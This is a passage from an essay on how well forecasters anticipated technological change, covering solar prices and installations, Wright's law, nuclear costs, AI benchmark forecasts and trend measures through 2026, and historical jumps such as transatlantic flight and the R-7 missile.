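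Some analysts had predicted a fall. In October 2025 the IEA forecast that additions would drop from almost 600 GW that year to just over 500 GW in 2026, according to TaiyangNews' *IEA Forecasts Around 540 GW Annual Solar PV Growth By 2035*. As late as August 2026, BloombergNEF expected 649 GW. The IEA, which has the worst reputation for pessimism, thus came closer on the year the market turned, though a forecaster who expects growth to stop every year will eventually be right. BloombergNEF's Jenny Chase and colleagues call the new situation "uncharted territory", according to Joule Post.

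### A price forecast from 2013

Price forecasts did better. Farmer and Lafond applied their random walk with drift to solar modules. From 33 yearly changes in the natural logarithm of the price up to 2013, they estimated a drift of −0.10 and a volatility of 0.15, then forecast the price for each year to 2030. Seventeen years at that drift reduce the price by about 82%, so the middle forecast for 2030 is about 15 cents a watt in 2013 money.

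They also estimated a chance of about 5 per cent that the price in 2030 would be no lower than in 2013. Their formula gives a typical error of about 1.03 in the logarithm of the price after 17 years. For the price not to fall, its logarithm would have to be at least 1.7 above the forecast, or 1.65 times the typical error, which has a probability of about 5 per cent on a bell curve. The result depends on letting each year's shock carry over partly into the next. Without that, the typical error shrinks to 0.76 and the chance of no fall to about 1 per cent.

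For 2026 the same formula gives a middle forecast of 22 cents and about a two-in-three chance of a price between 9 and 53 cents. American consumer prices have risen by roughly 40 per cent since 2013, so in 2013 money the European price is now about 9 cents, at the bottom of that range, and the American price is about 28 cents, slightly above the middle forecast. For modules to cost as much in 2030 as in 2013, the American price would have to triple within four years and the European price would have to rise about ninefold.

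The forecast has held up well so far, but this is a weak test because the top of its 2026 range is almost six times the bottom. Current prices also reflect tariffs in America and, in Europe, distributors clearing stock from cancelled projects. Still, a wide range reflected the real uncertainty. Farmer and Lafond compared their forecast with earlier surveys of experts, and individual experts' ranges for the cost of solar electricity looked narrow next to the forecast's range for modules. The vaccine experts of 2020 also gave ranges that were too narrow.

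The model can also estimate when solar will become cheaper than a competing technology. Farmer and Lafond imagined a competitor that cost a third as much as solar in 2013 and, like coal, had no long-term price trend. At a drift of −0.10, solar needs ln 3 ÷ 0.10, or about 11 years, to close the gap, so the two prices would be equal in 2024. Extra noise in the competitor's price makes the date less certain but does not change the central estimate.

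### Wright's law

A time trend describes how fast prices fall but does not explain why. Wright's law, which ties cost to cumulative production, offers one possible explanation. Theodore Wright found the pattern in 1936 in the cost of building aeroplanes:

cost = c₀ × Qʷ

Here Q is cumulative production, c₀ is the cost of the first unit and w is a negative number. Each doubling of Q multiplies the cost by 2ʷ. If w is −0.32, each doubling cuts the cost by 20 per cent.

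The law matches a plain time trend as long as production grows exponentially. In Lafond and colleagues' formula, the drift is then w × r, where r is the yearly rise in the logarithm of cumulative production. If each doubling cuts the price by 20 per cent, cumulative production has to grow by about 36 per cent a year for the price to fall by 10 per cent a year, as solar's has.

The IEA now expects that growth to slow, so Wright's law and the old time trend give different price forecasts. Touriño Jacobo (2026), in *IEA forecasts 3.6TW of new solar PV by 2031*, reports the agency's latest forecast. It would raise total capacity from about 2,950 GW to about 6,550 GW in six years, little more than one doubling. If prices fall 20 per cent with each doubling, modules would become about 23 per cent cheaper by the end of 2031, while the time trend gives 45 per cent. If the IEA forecast turns out too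 low, the Wright's law price forecast would be too high.

A forecast from Wright's law is thus only as good as the production forecast behind it, and production is what solar forecasters got most wrong. When Lafond and colleagues tested the law on past data, they assumed that the forecaster knew future production. The direction of cause is also uncertain, because cheaper panels increase sales and more sales may make panels cheaper. Researchers have had trouble separating these explanations because production of most goods grows steadily. A few irregular years in the solar market should help, since forecasters can estimate w more precisely when production growth varies, according to Lafond and colleagues' formula.

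### Nuclear power

Solar and nuclear power appeared at about the same time. According to Farmer and Lafond, the first commercial nuclear plant opened in 1956, when solar power cost $256 per watt. Since then the cost of electricity from new American nuclear plants has varied a great deal but generally risen by a factor of two or three. For several decades, forecasts of American nuclear costs were too low by roughly a factor of three.

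Anyone who assumed that nuclear power would get cheaper with experience, as aeroplanes had, would have made the same mistake as those forecasters. Extrapolating from nuclear power's own costs would have worked better once they had begun to rise, but that takes years of data. In 1956 neither nuclear nor solar power had such a record, so forecasters could not have used a time trend or Wright's law to tell which would become cheap.

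## AI since 2021, steady trends and surprised forecasters

AI forecasters have had plenty of data to extrapolate from, unlike the energy forecasters of 1956. Since 2021, several groups have collected numerical forecasts of how well AI systems would do on standard tests by given dates, then checked them against the results. Most of these forecasts were too low, and one placed a result three years too late, even though the broadest measures of AI progress rose fairly steadily for long stretches.

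### The 2021 contest

In August 2021 Jacob Steinhardt, a professor at Berkeley, commissioned forecasts through Hypermind, a French prediction market. Professional forecasters estimated the best score any AI system would reach on four benchmarks, or standard tests, by 30 June of each year from 2022 to 2025. Each question had a $5,000 prize pool. Two of the benchmarks were MATH, which contains problems from mathematics contests, and MMLU, which contains multiple-choice exams from high-school to postgraduate level. The other two tested video recognition and the ability to recognize what is in pictures altered to fool the system.

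*AI forecasting one year in* (Steinhardt, 2022) compares forecasts made in 2021 with the results a year later. When the forecasts were made, the best score on the MATH benchmark was 6.9 per cent. The forecasters expected 12.7 per cent by June 2022 and just over 50 per cent by June 2025. The score in June 2022 was 50.3 per cent, about three years ahead of the forecast. On the MMLU benchmark they expected 57.1 per cent by June 2022, and the best system scored 68 per cent. The forecasters had considered scores this high very unlikely on both benchmarks. Progress on recognising video was also somewhat faster than forecast, but progress on recognising altered pictures was somewhat slower.

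Hypermind's software limited how wide a range people could enter, which may explain part of the miss. But Steinhardt had also paid about $2,500 for a forecast of MATH from Samotsvety, a group with a good record, and its software had no such limit. Samotsvety gave only about a one-in-four chance of a score above 50.3 per cent even in 2026.

The record on MATH was about 7 per cent until 30 June 2022, the day the forecasts fell due, when it jumped with the publication of Google's Minerva model. Had the forecasts fallen due a day earlier, they would have looked too optimistic. The forecasters expected the odds of a right answer (right answers divided by wrong ones) to double in the first year, but the odds rose almost fourteenfold. By June 2023 the best score was 69.6 per cent, so in the second year the odds rose only about 2.3 times, close to the pace the forecasters had expected in the first.

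People who took the first surprise seriously did much better the second time. In July 2022 Steinhardt registered forecasts for June 2023, which he later graded in *AI forecasting two years in* (Steinhardt, 2023). The MATH result fell at the 41st percentile of his range and the MMLU result at the 66th, so he had slightly overestimated progress on MATH and slightly underestimated it on MMLU. The crowd on Metaculus did about as well. Hypermind's forecasters were again far too low on MMLU, even though Steinhardt had publicly pointed out that combining two published methods would already beat their median.

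One participant wrote in a comment on Steinhardt's second report that he had skipped the MMLU question because he had known GPT-4's result many months before the public did.

### The persuasion tournament

In 2022 the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament asked 169 people for forecasts on AI, pandemics, nuclear weapons and climate. Some were experts in those subjects, and others were superforecasters, generalists with strong records on other questions. The Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong* grades the 38 of the tournament's 172 questions that have resolved. The table gives the probability each group assigned to the actual outcome on each of four AI questions.

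| Result | Superforecasters | Experts |
|---|---|---|
| Score on MATH | 9.3% | 21.4% |
| Score on MMLU | 7.2% | 25% |
| Score on QuALITY, a reading test with long passages | 20.1% | 43.5% |
| Gold at the International Mathematical Olympiad by July 2025 | 2.3% | 8.6% |

Both groups expected slower progress than occurred, and the superforecasters were further off on every question. If the four results were independent, multiplying the probabilities would favor the experts by about 65 to 1. But anyone who underestimated language models would have missed on all four, so the evidence for the experts is much weaker than that.

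The superforecasters had trouble with MATH from the tournament's first round, when they put their 95th percentile for 2024 at 55 per cent. Minerva passed 50 per cent at about the time they were submitting, and they may not have had time to take it into account. They raised their forecasts in the final round.

The superforecasters and experts did not underestimate progress in every technology. Superforecasters expected hydrogen made with renewable electricity to cost $4.50 a kilogram in 2024, and experts expected $3.50, but it cost $7.50. Across all 38 questions the two groups were about equally accurate, and individuals in neither group were more accurate than a simple program that extended the current trend.

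### A medal and an argument about jumps

Mathematics was also the subject of a well-known disagreement between the AI researchers Paul Christiano and Eliezer Yudkowsky. Christiano expects progress in a well-funded field to be mostly gradual, so that a slightly worse system precedes any remarkable one. In their 2021 exchange, Yudkowsky accepted that some earlier system will always look like a forerunner, but argued that its effects could still be far smaller. He pointed out that the first nuclear reactor was almost critical an hour before it was critical, and that the first AlphaFold was not accurate enough to replace laboratory methods of finding protein structures, though its successor was.

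Christiano and Yudkowsky looked for a question on which they would give different odds, and chose whether an AI would win gold at the International Mathematical Olympiad, the leading contest for school students, by 2025. In February 2022 Christiano put the chance at about 8 per cent, according to a post quoted in *Will an AI get gold on any International Math Olympiad*, a prediction-market discussion. Yudkowsky had put it at 16 per cent or more. AI systems reached the gold-medal standard in July 2025.

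Yudkowsky and Christiano both thought an AI was unlikely to win gold at the International Mathematical Olympiad by 2025, so neither predicted it. Yudkowsky gave it about twice the probability that Christiano did, so the result is modest evidence for Yudkowsky's view. It counts more against Christiano's forecast than against his theory that progress is gradual. Someone who held that theory could have expected gold in 2025 by assuming a steeper trend, which the change in MATH benchmark scores between 2022 and 2023 would have supported.

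### Forecasts for 2025 and 2026

By the end of 2024, AI had been surprising forecasters for several years. The AI Digest, a website about AI progress, asked its readers to forecast the state of AI at the end of 2025, and 421 people replied. Epoch AI's *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress* compares their median answers with the results.

| Question | Starting level | Median forecast | Result |
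|---|---|---|---|
| RE-Bench (machine-learning research problems; 1 is a human expert) | 0.60 | 1.1 | 1.13 |
| SWE-bench Verified (fixing real software) | 55% | 88% | 80.9% |
| Cybench (computer security contests) | 35% | 62% | 82% |
| OSWorld (simple tasks on a computer) | 24.5% | 60% | 72.6% |
| FrontierMath (very hard mathematics) | 2% | 40% | 40.7% |
| Yearly revenue rate of OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI | $4.7 billion | $16 billion | $30.4 billion |
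| Americans who name technology as the country's top problem | about 0.4% | 2% | about 0.6% |

These forecasts were much better than those of 2021 and 2022. Two of the five benchmark forecasts were almost exactly right, two were too low and one was too high. Around the time of the survey, OpenAI announced its o3 model, which raised the best FrontierMath score from 2 to 24 per cent and the best SWE-bench score to 71.7 per cent. Forecasters who knew this had less progress left to predict.

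Forecasters did worse on effects outside the laboratory. Their starting figure for revenue was out of date, and the true one was about $6.4 billion. Even tripling the correct figure would have given only $19.2 billion, which was too low because revenue grew by a factor of 4.8 in a year. If growth was steady, the companies passed $16 billion about seven months into 2025, five months earlier than forecast. The error was about 40 per cent of the lead time, which would fail Mullins's 30 per cent standard.

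The forecasters erred in the opposite direction on public concern. They expected the share of Americans naming technology as the top problem to grow about fivefold, and it grew by perhaps half. Many of these forecasters follow AI closely, and half of them expected machines to outdo people at every task by 2030. People who think a subject is important easily overestimate how soon others will agree.

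Ajeya Cotra, a researcher at METR, an organisation that tests AI models, published her forecasts for 2026 in mid-January. In Planned Obsolescence's *Hurtling through 2026*, written five months before the year ended, Cotra reports that her forecast of the length of task AI could complete already looked clearly too low by early March. Her forecast that AI would not be able to get a paper into a top mathematics journal also seemed wrong, though on a closer look the case was more ambiguous.

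### How the steady trends work

Three measures of AI progress have been regular enough to extrapolate. One is training compute, the number of arithmetic operations used to train a model. Researchers estimate it by multiplying the number of chips by their speed, the share of that speed achieved in practice, and the length of the training run. In 2024 Epoch AI estimated that the training compute of leading models was growing by a factor of four to five each year. Sarma, Bhatt and colleagues (2026), in the RAND report *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis*, think compute trends have real predictive value because they follow from the economics of hardware. But compute is an input, and forecasters cannot tell from it what a model will be able to do.

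Another is METR's time horizon, which uses the length of tasks as a measure of their difficulty. METR finds out how long skilled people take over each of a large set of tasks, mostly in software, and then has an AI model try the same tasks. The model usually succeeds at short ones and fails at long ones. METR fits a curve to the results:

P = 1/[1 + (t/h)^β]

Here P is the chance that the model succeeds at a task that takes a person time t, and β sets how quickly that chance falls as tasks get longer. When t equals h, the chance is one half, so h is the model's 50 per cent time horizon. In AXRP's *David Rein on METR Time Horizons* (2026), a METR researcher explains a typical result, a horizon of 4 hours and 50 minutes for Claude Opus 4.5. This is how long the work would take a person, not how long the model spends on it.

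METR first estimated that the horizon doubled every seven months, which means it grew about 3.3 times a year. It noted that growth might have sped up in 2024, but it had only six data points for this. *METR Time Horizons*, an online post about METR's later update, puts the doubling time for recent models at about three and a half months, or growth of roughly ten times a year. Starting from Opus 4.5, the horizon after one year would be about 16 hours at the old rate and about 52 hours at the new one. A forecaster using the old rate would expect a 16-hour horizon after twelve months, but at the new rate it would arrive after six. Under Mullins's standard that forecast fails, although the trend is smooth on either estimate.

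In November 2026, Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues reported for METR, in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*, that the abilities most relevant to AI research are also getting harder to measure.

The Epoch Capabilities Index covers more ground, because it combines many benchmarks into one scale. It does this much as an intelligence test does, by estimating the ability of each test-taker and the difficulty of each test together:

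score = 1/[1 + e^(−a(C − D))]

C is the model's ability, D is the difficulty of the benchmark, and a sets how sharply scores rise as ability passes difficulty. A model whose ability equals a benchmark's difficulty scores 50 per cent on it. Epoch AI uses software to find the values that best fit all the known scores, so it can compare two models even if they were tested on different benchmarks. The size of a point depends on this formula and on which benchmarks people have built, so a 10-point rise need not mean the same thing at every level.

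In September 2026 Epoch AI estimated that the best score had grown by about 14 points a year since September 2024. In November it reported in *The Epoch Brief* that Claude Fable 5.2 had set a record of 174, which was above the trend and five points above the previous best. Five points is about four months' progress at the earlier rate, so the departure from the trend was small.

The change of slope in 2024 was more serious. *nostalgebraist's Shortform*, a blogger's collection of short posts, notes that the slope roughly doubled around the arrival of reasoning models, which work through a problem at length before answering. *The Case Against a Single AI Speed Limit* (Lorica, 2026) reports that GPT-4o scored 127 on the index and o3 scored 149. A forecaster who started from GPT-4o in May 2024 and assumed the older rate of about 7 points a year would have expected about 145 in November 2026.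 That is 29 points too low, or about four years' progress at the older rate. A forecaster who started from o3 in April 2025 and assumed 14 points a year would have expected about 171, which is too low by less than three months' progress at that rate.

Epoch AI looked for the same acceleration in other data, and *Have AI capabilities accelerated* reports no change of pace in one of its four measures. That measure comes from a benchmark that gives a model only five attempts to submit working code and no outside tools. Developers have not concentrated their recent training on that kind of problem, which may be why progress on it has not sped up.

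Each company may also have had its own break in trend. By nostalgebraist's account, the rate of progress roughly doubled once at each company, in 2024 at OpenAI and in late 2025 at Anthropic. The frontier, meaning the best model's score at the time, followed first OpenAI and then Anthropic. Cotra's *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now* (2026) summarizes METR's finding that progress at Anthropic was about twice as fast in the year to October 2026 as in the year before. Outsiders cannot easily judge the reasons, because Anthropic removed most of the evidence METR found most informative from METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026).

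### A break in pretraining loss

Training a language model has two main stages. In pretraining, the model learns to predict the next token (a word or piece of a word) in a vast amount of text. In reinforcement learning, it then practises tasks such as solving problems and writing code, and the developer rewards good results. Pretraining loss measures only how good the model is after the first stage.

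Raschka (2026), in *Pre-training is (still) not plateauing*, explains the calculation with the sentence "I really like chocolate". The tester gives the model the first three words and looks up the probability p it assigned to "chocolate". The tester does this for every token in a text the model has not seen and averages the negative logarithms:

loss = −(1/n) Σ ln pᵢ

*Perplexity and Intelligence* (Pachocki, 22 November 2026) gives the loss of several OpenAI models, where a lower loss means better predictions. GPT-3.5 had a loss of about 0.99, GPT-4 about 0.91, and a recent model that had begun to produce major results in mathematics about 0.76. The typical probability the model gave to the correct next token therefore rose from 37 per cent to 40 and then to 47.

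Two days later METR published an analysis of these data, *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss* (Cotra and Denain, 2026). It plots the losses of 13 OpenAI models against their release dates and fits two straight lines that join at a break. The loss fell by about 0.022 a year until February 2026 and by about 0.156 a year after that, about seven times as fast. A forecaster who applied the slower rate from GPT-4's release in March 2023 would have expected a loss of 0.76 in about 2030, but OpenAI reached that loss in 2026.

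The size of the break is uncertain. This kind of fit has four adjustable numbers, which is a lot for 13 points, and only the models since February determine the second slope. OpenAI measured the loss on its own computer code, so the result may not hold for other kinds of text. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence*, adds that the test set is small and that OpenAI changed how it divides text into tokens between GPT-4 and GPT-4o, which alone can shift the average. The philosopher Toby Ord suspects that the shape of the curve is a measurement artefact. Mowshowitz doubts this but considers it possible.

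A real break could also have a less dramatic explanation. gw (2026), in *gw's Shortform*, a series of short online posts, argues that OpenAI failed to scale up pretraining for about two years and then solved the problem. The gains from two years of ordinary research, and from computing power that was already available, would then have arrived within months. In that case the seven-fold rate reflects a temporary catch-up, and extending it would be a mistake. The rival explanation, that AI now helps to improve AI, would give more reason to expect fast progress to last.

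Loss is also a poor guide to overall ability. GPT-4o and o3 had about the same loss but differ by 22 points on Epoch's index, about a year and a half of progress at the recent rate. Lorica credits much of the gain to reinforcement learning. Kaplan (2026), who published Anthropic's loss curve in reply to OpenAI's, makes the same distinction in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*. Loss can be used to forecast how strong a model will be after pretraining, but it does not depend on the training that follows. From 2023 to late 2025, OpenAI's loss hardly changed while its models improved a great deal.

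Outsiders couldn't have used this measure anyway, because the break came in February 2026 and OpenAI didn't publish the data until November. Even insiders could not easily have worked out what the numbers meant for particular tasks. Mowshowitz quotes Yudkowsky's comment on the chart that "not one soul upon the Earth" had predicted which abilities would appear at which level of loss.

### How a steady trend produces sudden results

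Computer security tests in 2026 show how abruptly a particular ability can arrive while general measures climb. The UK AI Security Institute tests whether AI models can break into simulated company networks. In April, a model beat the institute's small, weakly defended network for the first time. In December, the institute reported in *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy, our hardest cyber range to date* that two OpenAI models had got through its hardest network in every run they completed. A somewhat earlier OpenAI model had never succeeded on that network. The conditions favoured the attackers, since nobody was defending the network and a mistake in the setup gave the models extra access.

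The AI Digest's forecasters also underestimated progress in security. Their forecast for Cybench was 20 points too low, and they gave only a 60 per cent chance that OpenAI would raise its rating of its models' cyber risk from "low" to "medium" during 2025. By December 2026 OpenAI rated the two models "critical", the highest level.

Arithmetic explains part of the jump. A long task succeeds only if every step does. If a task has n steps and the model gets each one right with probability p, the chance of finishing is

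P(success) = pⁿ

On a task with 30 steps, a model that is right 90 per cent of the time at each step finishes about 4 per cent of the time, and one that is right 99 per cent of the time finishes about 74 per cent. This calculation is only a rough guide, because real models can retry a step that fails. Still, a modest improvement in reliability can turn a task that a model rarely finishes into one it usually finishes, and a forecaster who tracked only finished attempts would see a sudden jump after a long period with almost no successes.

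The same arithmetic makes other forecasts too early. In April 2019 Elon Musk told Tesla's investors to expect more than a million robotaxis on the road in 2020. Tesla carried its first paying robotaxi passengers in June 2025, with a small fleet in Austin, Texas. A car makes a very large number of decisions in a year, and a rare mistake can kill someone, so a system that drives well 99 per cent of the time can impress in a demonstration but be useless as a taxi. Most of the work lies in the last fraction of a per cent, and a forecaster who extrapolates from the demonstration will therefore expect the product years too soon.

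The other event of 2026 was the proof of the Riemann hypothesis, a conjecture about the distribution of prime numbers that had been unproven since 1859. The newsletter Understanding AI reported in November that Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, had released a proof on the 20th, found with the company's AI model, Claude. The proof is in Lean, a language in which a computer checks every step, and Lean's community certified it the next day.

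Cotra's January forecast about mathematics journals was reasonable when it was written, but it concerned a much easier achievement than what followed. Within ten months, AI had settled one of the most famous problems in mathematics. Anyone who had taken the 2022 MATH results as a warning would have expected fast progress in the subject, but they could not have predicted from the trend in test scores that this problem would be solved this month.

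Epoch's formula shows why. To predict when a model will pass a test, a forecaster needs the test's difficulty, D, and can estimate it only from the scores of models that have passed part of the test. MATH and FrontierMath contain many problems, so a weak model gets a few right, and forecasters can use its score to estimate how hard the rest are. The Riemann hypothesis is a single problem that every earlier model and every mathematician had failed to solve. Those failures show only that its difficulty is above the level of the best model so far, which could mean 5 points above or 500.

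The index rises by 14 points a year, so if forecasters had known the problem's difficulty to within 28 points, they could have dated the proof to within about two years. The faster the progress, the less an error in the threshold shifts the predicted date, as in the random-walk model. But there is usually no basis for putting a figure on the difficulty of a problem that nobody has solved.

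## What made arrivals foreseeable or surprising

Forecasters who followed AI's overall scores could see the general trend but not when a particular ability would arrive. In almost all of the older cases, somebody likewise foresaw part of what happened, but the part that people missed varied. Smallpox has two rows in the table because the vaccine and the eradication campaign were very different forecasting problems.

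| Case | Speed | Smoothness | Who foresaw it, and how far ahead | What the surprise was about |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Atomic bomb | Under six years from the first American committee to a weapon | Jump worth thousands of years | American academy committee, three to four years | For outsiders, its existence; for insiders, its cost and force |
| Smallpox vaccine | One successful trial after about twenty years of inquiry | Jump, with no earlier vaccine | Nobody | The discovery itself |
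| Smallpox eradication | From 31 countries with endemic smallpox to none in about ten years | Mostly steady fall | WHO planners, ten years (ten months out) | That it worked, after other campaigns had failed |
| GPS | 21 years from approval to full operation | Planned steps, long delays | Its designers, 21 years for the design but not the date | The date and the civilian uses |
| Protein structure prediction | Best score up 29 points in two years | Flat for a decade, then jumps | Trend followers, who expected in four years what took two | How soon, and how accurate |
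| mRNA vaccines | Thirty years without a product, then eleven months | Long wait, then a burst | Moderna, about eight months | Speed and efficacy |
| Solar power | Price down about 10 per cent a year since 1980 | Fairly steady | Trend followers, on price, 13 years so far | How much the world installed |
| AI since 2021 | Best overall score up 14 points a year since 2024 | Mostly steady, with changes of slope | Steinhardt in 2022, one year, on test scores | Test scores, then particular abilities |

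In these cases, the speed of a change is a poor guide to how well people foresaw it. The bomb came within the academy committee's window, while GPS, which took far longer, missed its projected date by almost ten years. Smoothness is no better a guide, since the biggest jump in the table had a schedule and official forecasters got the steadiest trend badly wrong.

These cases are a biased sample, because they are all famous and the technologies all arrived. We can't use them to estimate how often a fast technology is foreseeable. But they can refute the claim that fast or abrupt change is always a surprise, because that takes only one counterexample.

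### Mechanisms and trends

Knowing how a technology would work helps people predict whether it will arrive more than when. Physicists could calculate that a lump of uranium-235 would explode, and engineers could show on paper that four satellites were enough to fix a position. Jenner had no theory of how vaccination worked, and nobody foresaw the vaccine. Protein structure prediction is a weaker example. Biologists had good reason to think that a protein's sequence determined its shape almost fifty years before computers could predict it reliably.

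A theory can also make forecasts worse, leaving people more surprised than if they had never heard of it. Superconductors are materials that lose all electrical resistance below a certain temperature, and physicists had been slowly raising the record temperature since 1911. They understood a 1957 theory to rule out superconduction above about 30 kelvin (−243°C). In 1986, as Grace recounts, researchers found a ceramic that superconducted at around that limit. A related material superconducted above 90 kelvin the next year, and by 1988 the record was about 125 kelvin.

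A measured trend helps more with predicting the date. Trends worked for solar prices and, after the first shock, for AI test scores. The trend in protein scores predicted the academic groups' results quite well, but not those of the newcomer that beat them. The agencies that underestimated solar installations had a good trend but assumed it was about to stop. The bomb's forecasters had no trend, but some of them did well by adding up the construction work.

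### Thresholds, and why speech recognition felt sudden

In 1962 IBM showed a machine that could recognise 16 spoken words. By 1976 a system at Carnegie Mellon University recognised 1,011, so vocabulary had doubled about every two years and four months. In 1990 people could buy dictation software that required a pause after each word, and by 1996 a commercial product could follow continuous speech. Yet many people first found speech recognition useful only in the 2010s, when it came with their phones and speakers, and to them it seemed to have become good suddenly.

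Errors multiply over a sentence, as they do over the steps of a long AI task. The chance that a system gets all ten words of a sentence right is

0.55¹⁰ ≈ 0.3% at 55 per cent accuracy

0.75¹⁰ ≈ 6% at 75 per cent

0.95¹⁰ ≈ 60% at 95 per cent

The first 20-point gain leaves the system useless, but the second makes it something people might use every day. A customer would have noticed only the second gain, even though an engineer who plotted the error rate would have seen two equal steps.

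A threshold causes surprise when people don't know where it is. In smallpox eradication, everyone knew the threshold was zero cases, and managers could see how far they were from it. For speech recognition, by contrast, a forecaster had to guess how many mistakes people would put up with. For a famous unsolved problem in mathematics, nobody could say even roughly how good a system had to be to solve it.

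### Money, secrecy and parallel routes

Concentrated funding made the dates of the atomic bomb and the COVID-19 vaccines more reliable, because governments could spend more to avoid delays. Budget cuts and a change of rocket delayed GPS by years. But money helps only if the tools are adequate. The malaria campaign had far more money than smallpox eradication did, and it failed. Visible spending doesn't guarantee good forecasts either. In 2020 it was widely known that governments were paying for vaccines, but most forecasters still expected them later than they arrived.

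Secrecy explains a lot of what surprised outsiders. It hid the bomb, DeepMind's second protein system and OpenAI's pretraining data. But outsiders also misjudged GPS and solar power, even though auditors and industry groups published the figures every year.

Having several routes to the same goal makes it easier to predict that one will succeed but harder to predict which. The atomic bomb, the COVID-19 vaccines and the laser all fit this pattern. *Observed patterns around major technological advancements* (Korzekwa, 2022) reports that few of the researchers racing to build a laser expected the winning design to work. Protein structure prediction is a partial exception, because dozens of groups were working in parallel, yet the trend in their scores still suggested a later date than the actual one.

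### Demand and regulation

A project that needs only one committed customer is easier to forecast than one that needs millions of willing buyers. The atomic bomb had such a customer in the American government, which wanted it and paid for it. GPS had one for its satellites but not for its civilian uses. Regulation can also speed up or delay a technology's arrival. It sped up the Covid-19 vaccines in 2020 and added to the delay of Moderna's flu vaccine.

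A forecaster could have known everything about shipbuilding in the 1850s and still not foreseen the steamship *Great Eastern*, because it was built mainly on the engineer Isambard Kingdom Brunel's belief that it was a good idea. Brunel designed it to carry passengers to the Far East, and it weighed about five times as much as any earlier ship. By Grace's account, it remained the largest ship on many measures for about forty years. The Far East route never had enough traffic for it, and it could not compete on the Atlantic either. After years of losses, its owners sold it to a company that used it to lay telegraph cable.

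### A wider sample of jumps

AI Impacts' *Discontinuous progress investigation* (2015, last substantially revised in 2020) covers many more technologies. It measures a jump by how many years early the progress came. Suppose a record stood at 600 units five years ago and had been rising by two units a year. If a new device reaches 800, the gain of 200 units would have taken 100 years at the old rate. It took five, so the jump is 95 years.

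The researchers examined 38 trends in 21 areas, from bridge spans to chess programs, and found 63 events that caused at least one jump of ten years or more. Ten of these caused a jump of more than a century that also stood out clearly from the earlier trend. In most of the rest, the past data were so sparse or noisy that a jump was not very remarkable.

About a third of the trends had a large, clear jump at some point. This is an upper bound on how common such jumps are, because the group paid the public for good examples of abrupt progress and then chose trends that seemed likely to contain jumps. Even so, some famous inventions produced no measurable jump. Penicillin, for example, caused none in the trend of American deaths from syphilis. The rating of the best chess program rose so smoothly that an advance in 2008 stands out for being just four years ahead of the trend.

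The 16 trends in a single feature of a product, such as the size of a ship, averaged 4.6 jumps each, while the other 22 averaged 0.7. One reason may be that a builder can push a single feature very far by giving up others. Measures may also be smoother when more people are trying to improve them. AI Impacts sees weak evidence for this in the Blue Riband, an unofficial title for the fastest liner across the Atlantic. Shipping companies competed for it between 1841 and 1909, and AI Impacts found only one jump in those years, of just ten years' progress.

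### Flying the Atlantic

In June 1919 John Alcock and Arthur Brown flew a modified bomber nonstop from Newfoundland to Ireland. They averaged 106 knots, four times the fastest liner's record. AI Impacts estimates that this jump equaled 351 years of progress at the previous rate.

Aircraft got faster gradually for 16 years before one could cross the Atlantic, so all of that progress showed up in the crossing record at once. The Wright brothers' first aeroplane could fly at about 30 miles an hour in 1903, roughly the speed of the record liner of 1909. Grace calculates that if it had been able to cross the ocean, it would have been only about six years ahead of the trend for ships. But it could fly only a few hundred feet, and the shortest crossing was about 1,600 miles.

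Forecasting this jump required watching range instead of speed. The Daily Mail had offered a large prize for the first crossing by air, and several teams prepared to fly as soon as the war ended and the contest resumed. The flight therefore did not surprise people who followed aviation, even though it was a huge jump on a graph of crossing speeds.

### The intercontinental missile

The next large jump in speed came in August 1957, when the Soviet Union successfully tested the R-7, the first intercontinental ballistic missile. In 1945 the fastest aircraft to cross the Atlantic had averaged 288 knots. AI Impacts' *Historic trends in long-range military payload delivery* estimates that the missile traveled at about 10,000 knots, a jump equal to about 500 years of progress at the earlier rate.

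A ballistic missile burns its fuel early and coasts the rest of the way, like a thrown stone, so its range depends on its speed. If we ignore air resistance and the curve of the Earth, a missile launched at 45 degrees with speed v travels a distance

R = v²/g

where g is the acceleration due to gravity, 9.8 metres per second squared. To cover 1,600 miles, or about 2,575 kilometres, v must be about 5 kilometres a second. The horizontal part of that speed is about 6,900 knots, close to the 7,000 that Grace gives. Any ballistic missile that could cross the Atlantic at all had to be about 24 times as fast as the best aircraft of 1945. The crossing record could not rise gradually if missiles were going to break it.

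Rocket progress was much less abrupt. In 1944 a German V-2 reached a height of about 175 kilometres. Under the same simplifications, a rocket that can rise that high can travel twice as far along the ground, or about 350 kilometres. Crossing the Atlantic therefore required about seven times the range, which takes only 2.7 times the speed. Someone who knew this could have predicted that the crossing record would jump as soon as rockets could fly that far.

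Grace argues that a person watching both trends could have made this forecast, but names nobody who did. Hindsight makes the forecast look easier than it was, because we know that rockets won and therefore which graph to look at. In 1945 a forecaster would have had to pick rockets out of several promising technologies and guess how much governments would spend on them. Grace's argument shows that the size of the jump was foreseeable, but gives much less reason to think the year was.

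### How much the choice of measure matters

The same figures can give jumps of very different sizes, depending on how we draw the earlier trend. For both Atlantic examples, AI Impacts used a straight line, which adds the same number of knots every year. The last column of the table repeats the calculation assuming a constant percentage rise each year, starting from the same records.

| Event | Old record | New record | Jump from a straight line | Jump from constant percentage growth |
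|---|---|---|---|---|
| Non-stop flight, 1919 | 26 knots | 106 knots | 351 years | About 100 years |
| R-7 missile, 1957 | 288 knots | About 10,000 knots | About 520 years | About 28 years |

Aircraft speed on the route had doubled between 1937 and 1945. If it had kept growing at that percentage rate, it would have taken about 40 years to reach 10,000 knots, and 12 of those years had already passed. The flight is a large jump on both calculations, but the missile is a large jump on only one. Because the trend covers only eight years, we can't tell from the data which calculation is right for the missile.

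How far ahead of its time a technology appears also depends on the measure and the trend line chosen. The Eiffel Tower was about 10,000 years ahead of the trend for the tallest structures ever built, but only 54 years ahead of the trend for freestanding structures still standing at the time. Nuclear weapons were about 7,000 years ahead in energy per unit of weight, but they were not clearly cheaper than ordinary explosives for the same energy. The *Great Eastern* was about 400 years ahead if ships grew steadily, but only 11 or 13 years ahead on a curve that bends sharply upwards, which fits the record of naval ships better.

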